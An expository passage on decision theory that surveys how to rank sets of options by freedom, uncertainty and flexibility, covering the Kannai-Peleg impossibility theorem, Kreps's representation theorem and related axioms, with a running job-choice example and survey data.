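2. {a,b} ~ {a,d}, because neither contains the other and a is the best job in both.
3. {a,d} ~ {a,b,c}, for the same reason.

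Transitivity and the two ties imply that {a,b} and {a,b,c} also tie, but the first comparison was strict. The comparisons therefore form a cycle with one strict step. The strict comparisons alone are still transitive: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. Gravel finds that this weaker property, called quasi-transitivity, needs no further assumption.

Gravel proves that a further condition is necessary and sufficient for full transitivity. Whenever one set offers more freedom than another, the person's preferences must already favour the freer set. The sets {d}, {c,d} and {b,c,d} satisfy this condition because each new job is better than all the earlier ones, but the best-option rule alone ranks these sets the same way. Gravel concludes that if the ranking is to be transitive, freedom can have instrumental value but not intrinsic value.

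This conclusion is too strong for someone who is willing to count options. The best-first rule ranks {a,b,c}, with three jobs, above {a,d}, with two, so it avoids the cycle above. The rule is transitive and gives c some value even though the graduate would never choose that job. The difficulty is more serious for someone who thinks that {a,b,c} and {a,d} are not comparable in freedom and wants to use preferences to rank them.

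### Essential options

An option is essential in a set if removing it leaves a set that offers less freedom. Requiring every set to contain at least one essential option is a weaker condition than strict monotonicity. Puppe and Xu attribute this condition to Puppe's *An Axiomatic Approach to "Preference for Freedom of Choice"* (1996).

Which options are essential depends on the ranking. Under the counting rule and the sum rule, every option is essential. Under the best-option rule, only a is essential in {a,b}. In Puppe's example with a threshold of 3, only a and b are essential in {a,b,c,d}. The idea is therefore compatible with views on which only some extra options matter.

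Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, use this idea to compare any two sets. They combine the two sets, identify the essential options in the combined set, and rank the original sets by how many of these each contains. They assume that adding options to a set never makes a redundant option essential, though it can make an essential option redundant.

They derive the rule from four further conditions:

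- If none of B's options is essential in the combined set, A is strictly better than B.
- Two sets tie if their options play exactly matching roles in determining what is essential.
- If all the options in A, B and {x} are essential when combined, and A is at least as good as B, adding x to A makes it strictly better than B.
- Adding non-essential options to either set does not affect the comparison, provided that all the original options remain essential.

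The rule can produce a cycle, even of strict preferences, despite its obvious appeal. Puppe and Xu give an abstract example with six options, which could be jobs. Suppose there is one excellent engineering job, three poor engineering jobs and two teaching jobs. The excellent engineering job makes the poor ones redundant, but not the teaching jobs. In any set without the excellent job, all the options are essential.

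1. The three poor engineering jobs beat the two teaching jobs, by three essential options to two.
2. The two teaching jobs beat the excellent engineering job, by two to one.
3. The excellent engineering job beats the three poor ones, by one to zero, because the poor jobs are no longer essential.

The judgements about which jobs are essential seem reasonable, so the problem is counting the essential jobs again for each pair of sets. A poor engineering job adds one to the count when the alternative is teaching, but nothing when the alternative is a better engineering job.

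Puppe and Xu prove that the rule is transitive only if any two options that are both essential in one set are either both essential or both inessential in every larger set. The engineering example violates this condition. A poor engineering job and a teaching job are both essential when they are the only two options, but only the teaching job remains essential once the excellent engineering job is available.

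This condition is very restrictive. A single ordering of the options must determine which are essential, namely those at the top. To compare two sets, the rule finds the best options in the two sets combined and counts how many of them each set contains. If no two options tie, this becomes the best-option rule, and if they all tie, it becomes the counting rule. Puppe and Xu point out that this ordering need not match the person's actual preferences. A person might have firm preferences but regard every option as essential, because some reasonable person could prefer it.

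Potoms and Lauwers (2013), in *Ranking opportunity sets, averaging versus preference for freedom*, study the same transitive rule and derive it from conditions that include a limited form of independence. Under this condition, adding the same new option to two sets must leave their ranking unchanged only when that option is no better than the best options already in both sets. The main difference from the best-option rule is that this rule rewards additional options when they are as good as the best one, but not when they are worse. If the graduate found a second job worth 10, adding it would improve {a}, but adding b still would not.

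### What people say they value

The theorems do not show whether people value options they would not choose. Ferreira and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries. Participants read about two otherwise identical men who needed minor surgery followed by four days in hospital. Each man's insurance plan let him choose from a list of one to three hospitals, each with separate percentage ratings for staff and comfort. The ratings did not affect the quality of the surgery.

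Each participant compared 15 pairs of lists and answered three questions about each pair: which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered. Sometimes a participant thought that plan A offered more freedom and that plan B's best hospital was at least as good as A's, but still judged A the better plan. The researchers counted this as evidence that the participant valued freedom intrinsically.

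By this test, 85 per cent of the participants who faced such a conflict valued freedom intrinsically at least once. They did so in 48 per cent of the relevant cases. Three of the comparisons show how much hospital quality mattered. The numbers in brackets are the ratings for staff and comfort.

| Larger list | Smaller list | Larger offers more freedom | Larger is the better plan | Smaller is the better plan |
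|---|---|---|---|---|
| (70,90), (71,89), (20,30) | (70,90), (71,89) | 55.2% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| (79,90), (77,91), (80,87) | (81,92) | 72.8% | 28.7% | 51.8% |
| (70,70), (50,71), (72,65) | (81,92) | 68.5% | 15.9% | 72.5% |

The single hospital in the last two rows beats all three alternatives on both ratings, so the best-first rule ranks it above the longer list in both rows. The number-first rule ranks the longer list higher in both. The share of people choosing the longer list was much lower when the three hospitals were worse, but it would have been the same in both rows if everyone had consistently followed one of these rules. This suggests that some people trade quality against number rather than giving either strict priority.

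The researchers also assigned each participant the rule that best fitted their answers. When judging freedom, 68 per cent were assigned rules based mainly on the number of options, including 38 per cent who were assigned the plain counting rule. When judging the plans overall, only 16 per cent were assigned such rules, while 37 per cent were assigned the best-option rule or one of its variants. The fit was far from perfect, especially for the overall judgements, where the assigned rule disagreed with an average of 30 per cent of a participant's answers.

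These results support van Hees's distinction between how much freedom a set offers and how valuable that freedom is. But many participants rejected the no-choice axiom. When each man had only one hospital, rated (80,80) for one man and (60,60) for the other, 42 per cent said the man with the better hospital had more freedom, and 55 per cent said the two were equally free.

The evidence for intrinsic value is suggestive but not conclusive. Participants judged hypothetical plans for other people, and their answers had no real consequences. They also answered the question about freedom before the one about the overall plan, which may have made freedom seem more important. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but wanted participants to consider both freedom and quality before judging the overall plan.

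Some participants may also have assumed that a longer list had practical benefits, such as a hospital closer to home. The researchers reply that hardly anyone would want the hospital rated (20,30) for this reason. Among participants who thought that adding this hospital gave more freedom without improving the best option, 49 per cent still judged the longer list better. But across all participants, more thought the hospital made the plan worse than better, so the survey gives little support to strict monotonicity as a general rule for overall value.

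### Measuring the space below the options

Fayard and colleagues propose a continuous trade-off between quality and diversity. They score each option on several dimensions of welfare and consider the region of all score combinations that at least one option in the set matches or exceeds on every dimension. For the single option (10,3), this region is a rectangle with sides 10 and 3. A second option enlarges the region only if it scores higher than the first on at least one dimension.

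They then add up value over the region. If v(x) is the value of a point x, and A* is the region for the set A, the score is

Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(x)) dx, taken over all x in A*.

The function φ represents the person's attitude to freedom. A function that rises steeply gives more weight to the best outcomes, while a flatter one gives relatively more weight to a broad range of outcomes. In their main example, the value of an option is the sum of its scores on two dimensions:

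| Set | Value of best option | φ(v) = v | φ(v) = v² | φ(v) = √v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10,3) only | 13 | 195 | 1,540 | 74.03 |
| Eight options from (1,8) to (8,1), each worth 9 | 9 | 204 | 1,302 | 83.95 |
| (2,10) and (5,5) | 12 | 210 | 1,475.8 | 83.55 |

Each choice of φ ranks a different set first. The measure is complete and transitive for any given φ, but the person has to choose φ. Fayard and colleagues leave how to elicit it to future work.

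An option that is no better than an existing one on any dimension adds nothing, so the measure violates strict monotonicity by design. If there is only one dimension, the region is a line from zero to the best option, so the measure gives the same ranking as the best-option rule, and {a} ties with {a,b}. The measure would reward the graduate for keeping b open only if it included a dimension on which b is better than a.

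The measure also avoids the sudden jump in Puppe's theorem. A near-duplicate of an existing option adds only a thin strip to the region, and the strip shrinks to nothing as the two options become identical. But equally valuable options can have regions of different sizes, so swapping one for the other can change the score, which violates preference-basedness.

More worryingly, the measure violates the extension condition. With φ(v) = v, the single option (7,5), worth 12, scores 210, while the single option (10,3), worth 13, scores 195. Squaring the values corrects this case but not others. For example, (6.5,6), worth 12.5, then scores about 1,778, while (10,3) scores 1,540. The measure rewards balanced options because they have more space below them, even when the person has no choice and would prefer the unbalanced one. A graduate who used it to choose between two agencies with one job each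 could end up in the job she likes less.

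## Sets from which chance chooses: the Kannai–Peleg theorem

Under the counting rule and its refinements, the graduate picks her own job. Suppose instead that her agency will assign her one, and she doesn't know how it decides. The set {b,c,d} now lists the jobs she might get. Economists call this complete uncertainty, because she knows which outcomes are possible but has no probabilities for them. A voter is in the same position if an election may end in a tie and an unknown chairman will pick the winner from the tied candidates.

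A set of outcomes leaves out some of what the decision-maker might know. Decision theorists usually list the possible states of the world and what each action leads to in each state, whereas a set records only which outcomes occur in at least one state. If nine states lead to a and one leads to d, the set is just {a,d}. Barberà and colleagues admit that this loses information, but reply that the number of states may only reflect an arbitrary way of dividing them, and that a long list of states may be too complex to use.

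Kannai and Peleg (1984), in *A note on the extension of an order on a set*, asked how someone who can rank single outcomes should rank sets of them. They imposed two conditions:

- Dominance: adding an outcome that is better than everything in a set makes the set strictly better, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set strictly worse.
- Independence, in its weak form: if A ≻ B and x is in neither set, then A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

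Dominance gives {a} ≻ {a,b} ≻ {b}, so any transitive ranking that satisfies it also satisfies the extension condition.

The obvious rules each violate either dominance or independence. Ranking sets by their average value satisfies dominance but not independence. It ranks {b}, which averages 8, above {a,b,c}, which averages 6.67. Adding d to both reverses the order, with {b,d} averaging 4.5 and {a,b,c,d} averaging 5.25, because d gets half the weight in the first set and a quarter in the second. Ranking sets by their total value satisfies independence but violates dominance, since it ranks {a,b} above {a}.

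A cautious person might rank sets by their worst outcome and use the best outcome to break ties. This worst-first rule satisfies dominance too, but it violates independence because it ranks {b} above {a,c}, and adding d to both sets reverses the ranking. Kannai and Peleg proved that no ordering satisfies both conditions when there are six or more outcomes.

### Why only the best and worst outcomes matter

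Their proof starts with a lemma: if a transitive ranking satisfies dominance and independence, every set ties with the set containing only its best and worst members. For the four jobs, this means {a,b,c,d} ~ {a,d}. The proof takes two steps:

1. By dominance, {a} ≻ {a,b} ≻ {a,b,c}, because each new job is worse than all the earlier ones. Adding d to {a} and {a,b,c} gives {a,d} ≽ {a,b,c,d}, by independence.
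2. Also by dominance, {b,c,d} ≻ {c,d} ≻ {d}, because b is better than c and d, and c is better than d. Adding a to {b,c,d} and {d} gives {a,b,c,d} ≽ {a,d}.

The same steps work for any finite set. The lemma does not assume completeness, yet it is hard to accept in some cases. It implies that a set of one terrible job and ninety-nine excellent ones ties with a set of just the terrible job and the best one. This is reasonable only if the graduate has no idea how the agency decides. If she thinks each job has even a modest chance of being chosen, the ninety-eight extra jobs should reassure her.

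### The theorem and its proof

Let x1, x2, …, x6 be six outcomes, ranked from best to worst. In the proof, we ask whether x3 is better than getting either x2 or x5 by chance.

1. Suppose {x3} ≻ {x2,x5}. Adding x6 to both gives {x3,x6} ≽ {x2,x5,x6}.
2. By the lemma, we can fill in the outcomes between the best and the worst without changing a set's rank, so {x3,x4,x5,x6} ≽ {x2,x3,x4,x5,x6}. But the second set is the first with x2 added, and x2 is better than everything in the first, so dominance requires the second to be strictly better.
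3. Since {x3} is therefore not better, completeness implies {x2,x5} ≽ {x3}. By dominance, {x3} ≻ {x3,x4} ≻ {x4}, so {x2,x5} ≻ {x4}.
4. Adding x1 to both gives {x1,x2,x5} ≽ {x1,x4}. Filling in the middle again gives {x1,x2,x3,x4,x5} ≽ {x1,x2,x3,x4}. But x5 is worse than everything in the second set, so dominance requires the first to be strictly worse.

Preferring the safe outcome leads to a contradiction when a very bad outcome is added to both sets. The worst cases are then equally bad, and the only remaining difference is that the risky set has a better best case. Preferring the risk leads to a contradiction when a very good outcome is added to both sets, because the best cases are then equally good and the safe set has a better worst case.

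The theorem requires completeness. Kannai and Peleg point out that both conditions hold for a partial ranking that puts A at least as high as B if A's best and worst outcomes are at least as good as B's best and worst, respectively. This ranking leaves {x3} and {x2,x5} unranked. With four jobs, it ranks 89 of the 105 pairs of sets, compared with 50 for set inclusion, and it puts the graduate's agencies in the order {a}, {a,b}, {b,c,d}, {c,d}. Comparing {a} with {b,c,d} was difficult when the graduate could choose, but is easy here because a is better than anything the other agency might assign. Maly (2022), in *Ranking Sets of Objects: The Complexity of Avoiding Impossibility Results*, notes that any transitive ranking that satisfies both conditions must extend this one, so any such ranking must put these four sets in the same order.

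Completeness is also hard to defend on Kannai and Peleg's own interpretation. They imagine a device, possibly a random one, that selects one member from every set. A is at least as good as B if, for every reasonable device, the person would rather have it select from A. The person could easily prefer {x3} under one reasonable device and {x2,x5} under another, and then neither set would be at least as good as the other.

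Another way to avoid the impossibility is to restrict independence. Prasanta Pattanaik and Peleg studied a rule called leximin, which compares the worst outcomes, then the second-worst if those are the same, and so on. If one set runs out first, the larger set ranks higher. Leximin gives a complete ordering and satisfies dominance for any number of outcomes. It also satisfies independence when the new outcome is worse than everything in both sets, or when the two sets share no members. But it ranks {b,c} above {c} and {a,b,c} below {a,c}, which violates full independence. This makes sense for a cautious person, who welcomes b as an alternative to c but not as an alternative to a.

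### Versions with fewer outcomes

Orderings that satisfy both conditions do exist for up to five outcomes. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, give one for four outcomes. Applied to the graduate's jobs, it is

{a} ≻ {a,b} ≻ {a,c} ≻ {b} ≻ {b,c} ≻ {c} ≻ {a,d} ≻ {b,d} ≻ {c,d} ≻ {d},

where each larger set ties with the pair of its best and worst members. A graduate with this ordering avoids d at almost any cost, but will risk c for a chance of a.

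Stronger conditions produce a contradiction sooner. Barberà and Pattanaik (1984), in *Extending an order on a Set to the power set*, replaced weak independence with strict independence, under which strict preferences stay strict. Three outcomes are then enough:

1. By dominance, {x1} ≻ {x1,x2}. Adding x3 gives {x1,x3} ≻ {x1,x2,x3}.
2. By dominance, {x2,x3} ≻ {x3}. Adding x1 gives {x1,x2,x3} ≻ {x1,x3}, which contradicts the first step.

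This proof uses neither completeness nor transitivity, so giving up completeness no longer helps. It also uses dominance only when a second outcome is added to a single one. But strict independence is much too strong in this setting. It implies that adding x2 makes {x1,x3} worse, because adding x2 makes {x1} worse, and also that adding x2 makes {x1,x3} better, because adding x2 makes {x3} better. Weak independence avoids this contradiction because it allows {x1,x3} and {x1,x2,x3} to tie.

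Barberà and colleagues prove a third version, which keeps weak independence and adds neutrality. Neutrality says that only the order of the outcomes matters, so if someone prefers a middling outcome to an uncertain choice between a better and a worse one, she must do so for every such trio. Four outcomes now suffice:

1. Suppose {x1,x4} ≽ {x2}. Then {x1,x4} ≻ {x3} by dominance, and {x2,x4} ≻ {x3} by neutrality. Adding x1 gives {x1,x2,x4} ≽ {x1,x3}, so the lemma gives {x1,x2,x3,x4} ≽ {x1,x2,x3}. This violates dominance, because x4 is the worst outcome.
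2. Suppose instead {x2} ≻ {x1,x4}. Then {x2} ≻ {x1,x3} by neutrality. Adding x4 gives {x2,x4} ≽ {x1,x3,x4}, so {x2,x3,x4} ≽ {x1,x2,x3,x4}. This violates dominance, because x1 is the best outcome.

This version of the theorem does not rule out the graduate's ordering above, because that ordering violates neutrality. It ranks {a,c} above {b} but {a,d} below {b}. That seems reasonable if d is much worse than c, so neutrality is a doubtful condition for anyone who cares how bad the outcomes are as well as how they are ordered.

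### Searching for impossibility theorems by computer

Geist and Endriss automated the search for theorems of this kind. They first proved that if conditions of a certain logical form contradict each other for n outcomes, they also do so for any larger number, so a computer has to check only small cases. These conditions can apply to all sets and all outcomes, but any outcome they require to exist must belong to a set already mentioned.

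Even with six outcomes, there are too many orderings to check one at a time, because the 63 non-empty sets can be ordered in about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ ways. Geist and Endriss instead translated the conditions into a logical formula with 4,005 true-or-false variables, such as "A is at least as good as B". They gave it to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. The solver confirmed the Kannai–Peleg theorem in about five seconds.

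Geist and Endriss then tested every combination of 20 conditions from the literature, with up to eight outcomes. There were about a million combinations and nearly 8.5 million problems, but the search took roughly a day, because a contradiction between some conditions also rules out every larger combination containing them. It produced 84 impossibility theorems, each minimal in the sense that dropping any condition or outcome removes the contradiction. These include the theorems of Kannai and Peleg and of Barberà and Pattanaik, but not the version with neutrality, which Geist and Endriss could not express in their logical language.

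In 2000, Bossert, Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu published a mistaken proof that the worst-first rule is the only one satisfying four conditions, including independence. The survey by Barberà and colleagues repeats the result. Ritxar Arlegi pointed out in 2003 that the rule violates independence, as the example with {b} and {a,c} illustrates. The computer search found that no transitive ranking satisfies all four conditions if there are at least four outcomes.

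The search also suggests that independence is the main source of the impossibilities. Some of the 84 theorems do not use dominance, but all but one use some form of independence, and the exception simply combines a condition requiring aversion to uncertainty with one requiring the opposite. This pattern depends on the 20 conditions that Geist and Endriss chose, but it is consistent with the doubts about independence that the averaging rule and leximin raise.

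### Ranking only some of the sets

All these theorems assume the person must rank every non-empty set of outcomes. In practice, many sets may never come up. If the possible sets have no members in common and none differ by a single outcome, neither condition applies to them, so no contradiction arises.

Leaving out one set can be enough to avoid the impossibility. Maly reports that with six outcomes, an ordering can satisfy dominance and weak independence on all the sets except {x5,x6}. The lemma needs this set to build up from {x6} one outcome at a time. Leaving out {x1,x6} instead does not avoid the impossibility, because the proof never uses a set that contains both the best and the worst outcome.

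This solution depends on knowing which outcomes are the worst. The designer of a voting system has to fix the rules before seeing the voters' preferences, so the family of sets must work for every possible preference. Maly, Truszczyński and Woltran (2019), in *Preference Orders on Families of Sets*, studied families defined by networks, in which a set is allowed only if its members are connected. For example, suppose the graduate's employer will post her to one of three towns along a railway line, and the possible postings it names always form a continuous stretch of the line. The two end towns then never form a set on their own. Barberà and Pattanaik's proof requires all three pairs, so it does not apply here, and whichever town she likes best, an ordering exists that satisfies dominance and strict independence.

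For families from networks, the classification by Maly and colleagues gives an efficient test of whether dominance and strict independence are compatible for every preference. Maly later showed that no such test is likely to exist for families in general. Even for a single known preference, deciding whether a suitable ordering exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Requiring an ordering for every possible preference makes the problem harder.

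### When the agent has some control

None of this applies if the graduate chooses her own job. She can ignore b when she has a, so adding b to {a} does not make the set worse, and the second half of dominance fails. The best-option rule is then a complete ordering that satisfies weak independence with any number of options. Puppe's continuity theorem applies to sets from which the agent chooses, but relies on different conditions.

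Many real cases lie between free choice and pure chance. Suppose the graduate gets the job she chooses with probability p, and otherwise the agency assigns her one of the jobs at random. A set is then worth p times its best value plus (1 − p) times its average. For any p below 1, adding a job worse than all the others lowers the average and leaves the best value unchanged, so dominance holds in full. The theorem therefore implies that this ranking violates independence when there are at least six jobs of different values.

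With her values, four jobs are more than enough to show the violation. At p = 0.99, {a} is worth 10 and {a,b} is worth 9.99. Adding c to both reverses the order, since {a,c} is worth 9.96 and {a,b,c} about 9.97. The order would also reverse if the agency always decided, but here the differences are only around a hundredth of a point. The impossibility theorem therefore covers someone who is almost certain to choose for herself, but the violation matters little to her.

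Control can also fail because an option disappears, and then a worse option helps. Take the earlier example in which there is a 10 per cent chance that the employer withdraws a, and the other jobs are safe. If the agency assigns one of the remaining jobs at random with probability q, and otherwise she chooses, the sets are worth:

| Set | Value | Better than {a} if |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 9 | – |
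| {a,b} | 9.8 − 0.9q | q is below about 89% |
| {a,d} | 9.1 − 4.05q | q is below about 2.5% |

Neither monotonicity nor dominance is right for her in general. A good second job is worth adding to her options even if the agency usually decides, but a poor one is worth adding only if she is almost sure to make the choice herself.

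## Uncertain future preferences: Kreps's theorem

Even if the graduate is certain to choose her own job in the spring, she may not know what she will want then. The economist Tjalling Koopmans suggested in 1964 that people in this position choose between sets of options and leave the final choice for later. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) worked out which rankings of sets fit this description.

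### The axioms and what they exclude

Kreps considers a finite number of options. His first two axioms require the ranking to be an ordering and to satisfy monotonicity. The third, contraction consistency, requires that if adding an option improves a set, adding it also improves every subset of that set.

Kreps worded the last axiom differently, but Nehring and Puppe (1999) note in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities* that the two versions are equivalent given the other axioms.

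According to the theorem, a ranking satisfies the axioms if and only if there is a list of possible future tastes, and a value U(x,s) for each option x under each taste s, such that sets rank in the order of

V(A) = Σₛ max U(x,s), where the maximum is over all options x in A.

The graduate ranks sets as if she will learn her taste in the spring and then take the best job available. The values U(x,s) already include how likely each taste is.

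Such a person satisfies contraction consistency. If x improves A, then under some taste x beats everything in A, and therefore everything in any subset of A.

The ordering axiom excludes a graduate who has no view on how {a} compares with {b,c,d}. Monotonicity excludes anyone who would prefer to have an option removed. Contraction consistency excludes cases where an option becomes useful only when certain other options are available. Pattanaik and Xu's rule that counts groups of similar options violates this last axiom. If a minibus is similar to a car and to a coach, adding a coach to {minibus} leaves one group, but adding it to {car, minibus} raises the number of groups from one to two, a pattern that no list of tastes can produce.

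Nehring and Puppe think contraction consistency also suits rankings by diversity, because a set has all the diversity of any of its subsets. The minibus example is a problem for either this argument or the rule, and the rule seems more at fault because it treats similarity as all or nothing.

Kreps's axioms otherwise allow many orderings. Any ordering that satisfies strict monotonicity also satisfies contraction consistency, because adding an option always improves a set. The theorem therefore covers the counting rule, the best-first rule, the number-first rule and the sum rule. It also covers the best-option rule, which needs only one taste.

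### Building the tastes from the ranking

The proof constructs a list of tastes from the graduate's ranking, so the theorem does not need to assume that she has one in mind. In Nehring and Puppe's version, we take each set A and find the largest set that contains A and is as good as A. We then define a taste under which every option inside this largest set is worthless and all options outside it are equally good.

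Suppose there are only two jobs and she ranks {a,b} ≻ {a} ≻ {b}. The largest set as good as {b} is {b} itself, which gives a taste for a alone. In the same way, {a} gives a taste for b alone. If a is worth 2 under the first taste and b is worth 1 under the second, the sets score 3, 2 and 1, which matches her ranking. With more options, the tastes that come from worse sets need much larger weights, but suitable weights always exist.

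These tastes are artificial, because nobody expects to find every job either perfect or worthless. The theorem shows only that the graduate's ranking is consistent with uncertainty about her tastes, not that she is uncertain or that she expects to have these tastes.

### The weights make the ranking complete

Suppose the graduate does have two tastes in mind. Under her current taste, the jobs are worth a = 10, b = 8, c = 2 and d = 1. Under a changed taste, they would be worth a = 0, b = 8, c = 9 and d = 1. The scores depend on how much weight she gives each taste:

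| Set | Best under current taste | Best under changed taste | Score at equal weights | Score at 0.9 on current taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| {a,b} | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9.8 |
| {b,c,d} | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| {c,d} | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

Raising the weight on her current taste from 0.5 to 0.9 moves {a} from last place to second. {a} overtakes {c,d} at a weight of about 0.53 and {b,c,d} at about 0.82. Above the second weight, the order of all four sets stays the same, so a graduate who is fairly sure of her tastes doesn't need an exact weight to rank them.

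The scores reward a set both for good options and for variety that she might use. They do so by giving up two conditions from earlier theorems:

- Independence fails even in its weak form. At equal weights, {c,d} ranks above {a}, but adding b to both puts {a,b} above {b,c,d}. Job b adds 4 points to {a}, which has nothing to offer under the changed taste, and only 3 to {c,d}.
- Preference-basedness, one of the conditions in Puppe's continuity theorem, fails too. On its own, c scores 5.5 and a scores 5, but replacing a with c in {a,b} lowers the score from 9 to 8.5.

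Both violations seem reasonable. What an option adds depends on which tastes the rest of the set already serves.

Without weights, the tastes give only a partial ranking. Foster studied the unanimity ranking, which ranks A at least as high as B if A's best option is at least as good as B's under every taste on the list. Among the four agencies, it ranks only {a,b} above {a} and {b,c,d} above {c,d}, and set inclusion already ranks both pairs that way. Over all 15 sets, it ranks 80 of the 105 pairs, compared with 50 for set inclusion. The two tastes disagree on the remaining 25 pairs, so she cannot rank them without deciding how much each taste matters.

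Barberà and colleagues describe another of Foster's proposals, which completes the ranking without weights. It counts the options that a set matches or beats under every taste. The set {a,b} matches or beats a, b and d, so it scores 3. The set {b,c,d} also scores 3, {c,d} scores 2 and {a} scores 1. This gives an ordering, but it can depend on jobs that no agency offers. If the list of possible jobs included one worth 9 under her current taste and 0 under the changed taste, {a,b} would score 4 and {b,c,d} would still score 3.

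### Finding out which tastes she has

Kreps's theorem doesn't identify a unique list of tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate this with the counting rule. A simplified version uses three jobs and two different lists, each with three tastes. On the narrow list, each taste values one job at 1 and the others at 0. On the graded list, no taste is indifferent between any two jobs:

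| Job | Narrow list: values under its three tastes | Graded list: values under its three tastes |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| b | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| c | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |

On the narrow list, sets with one, two and three jobs score 1, 2 and 3. On the graded list, they score 3, 5 and 6. Both lists give the counting rule, although they have no taste in common. The combined list of six tastes also gives the counting rule, so a longer list need not mean that the person is more uncertain.

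This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read the list as the things the agent thinks might happen. Kreps later proposed this reading, and it is also what mainly interests Dekel and colleagues. They consider an agent who knows that she cannot list everything that might go wrong, but who can still rank sets of options. They hope to learn from her ranking which possibilities matter to her.

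Their solution is to let sets contain lotteries. Suppose one agency offers a choice between job a and a coin toss between b and c, and a second agency offers both of these and a coin toss between a and b. On the narrow list, both agencies score 2, because the extra coin toss is never better than both of the other offers. On the graded list, the extra coin toss raises the score from 4.5 to 5. Under one of that list's tastes, a is worth 1, b is worth 2 and c is worth 0, so the extra coin toss is worth 1.5 and the other two offers are worth 1 each. We could therefore find out which list fits the graduate by asking whether she cares about the extra coin toss.

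Dekel and colleagues prove that the list is essentially unique if every taste evaluates lotteries by their expected value. Apart from ordering and technical conditions, the proof assumes only that the agent is indifferent to being able to pick at random between the members of a set. When the list is unique, an agent who is more uncertain, in a sense they define, must have a longer list.

To get a sum over tastes, they add an independence axiom for mixtures. A mixture of two sets contains every lottery that combines, in fixed proportions, one member of each. The axiom says that if A is better than B, then A mixed with C is better than B mixed with C. The sum over tastes satisfies this axiom, although it violates the kind of independence that concerns adding the same option to both sets.

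The theorem about sums was false as originally stated. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) published a correction with a counterexample and an extra axiom, which stops the value of a set from changing too quickly as the set changes. The extra axiom is unnecessary if the ranking satisfies monotonicity. By the corrected theorem, a ranking has such a representation with only positive weights exactly when it satisfies ordering, continuity, independence and monotonicity and does not rank all sets as equal.

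Even with lotteries, the ranking doesn't reveal how likely the agent thinks each taste is. Suppose the graduate gives the changed taste a 10 per cent chance, but would then care nine times as much about her job, so that b is worth 72 and c is worth 81. She ranks all sets as she would if the two tastes were equally likely, with the original values. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, tries to separate beliefs from tastes by letting the ranking of sets depend on observable circumstances. Ahn and Sarver combine the ranking with the agent's later choices from the sets, which identifies both the probabilities and the size of the values if she anticipates those choices correctly.

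These methods need much more information than a ranking of the agencies. *Rationalizability of menu preferences* points out that, with lotteries, the person must rank sets of gambles as well as sets of outcomes. If she only needs to choose an agency, she can instead start from the tastes she thinks are possible and supply the weights herself. Turner measures the power of AI agents in the same way, by averaging the best achievable value over reward functions instead of tastes.

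### Preferences a reasonable person might have

Kenneth Arrow, like Kreps, based the value of flexibility on uncertain future preferences in a 1995 paper. Several tastes can matter even without such uncertainty. In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden judged a person's freedom by the preferences that a reasonable person could have in her position, whether or not she might ever have them herself.

Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, explains why this is attractive. Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, but a new government bans medical education and he comes to prefer farming. If we measure freedom by how many of his favourite options he has, the ban does not reduce his freedom once he has adapted. If wanting to be a doctor still counts as a reasonable preference, the ban makes him less free whatever he now wants.

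Jones and Sugden call an option significant in a set if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. As Barberà and colleagues report, they combined the no-choice axiom with two principles: adding a significant option makes a set better, and adding an insignificant option leaves it exactly as good. The three conditions conflict whenever every reasonable person prefers one option to another. Suppose the graduate's current and changed tastes are the only reasonable ones, so that everyone prefers b to d:

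1. Adding b to {d} adds a significant option, so {b,d} ≻ {d}.
2. Neither {d} nor {b} offers a choice, so {d} ~ {b}.
3. Adding d to {b} adds an insignificant option, so {b} ~ {b,d}.

By transitivity, {d} and {b,d} should tie, which contradicts the first step. The argument doesn't need completeness.

Someone who values freedom because it leads to better outcomes should give up the no-choice axiom, since {b} is clearly better than {d}. Sugden later argued that someone who values the exercise of judgement should instead give up the principle that significant options always help. Choosing between three closely matched jobs takes thought, but adding a fourth that is obviously better makes the decision easy.

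Pattanaik and Xu proposed a rule in 1998 that follows this second line. It counts the options in a set that are best under at least one reasonable preference. Both {a,b} and {b,c,d} score 2, because each has a different best job under each taste. The sets {a} and {c,d} score 1, since c is better than d under both. The rule violates monotonicity, because adding a job worth 11 under both tastes to {a,b} lowers its score from 2 to 1. The rule may be a good measure of how much there is to think about, but the graduate shouldn't use it to choose an agency.

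Their other 1998 rule also ignores an option if, under every reasonable preference, something in the opposing set is better. It ranks {b} above {d}, so it violates the no-choice axiom. Barberà and colleagues call both rules orderings, but this one can produce a cycle. If reasonable people agree only that the excellent engineering job is better than the three poor ones, the rule ranks the engineering and teaching jobs in the same cycle as Puppe and Xu's rule.

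All these approaches need some way to decide which preferences are reasonable. Costella describes two kinds of proposal. One applies a general standard of reasonableness, on which people are unlikely to agree. The other derives the preferences from a person's own deeper values, which others would struggle to discover and the person may not fully know. Costella instead proposes using the person's actual preferences, but only to judge whether an option helps her express herself.

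Nehring and Puppe read Kreps's theorem more broadly, so that it covers both flexibility and freedom. They let the tastes be any points of view from which someone evaluates the options, including some she knows she will never adopt. The theorem then also applies to people who know what they want, but the weights become harder to interpret because they can no longer be probabilities.

### Tastes as voters

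Combining several tastes into one ranking resembles combining the preferences of several voters. Dutta and Sen (1996), in *Ranking opportunity sets and arrow impossibility theorems*, showed that the two problems are formally similar and used the similarity to derive several rules for ranking option sets. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, concerns rules that turn any combination of individual orderings into a single ordering. If we replace voters with tastes and let each taste rank sets by their best option, its conditions become:

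- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of tastes.
- Unanimity: if A is better than B under every taste, A ranks above B.
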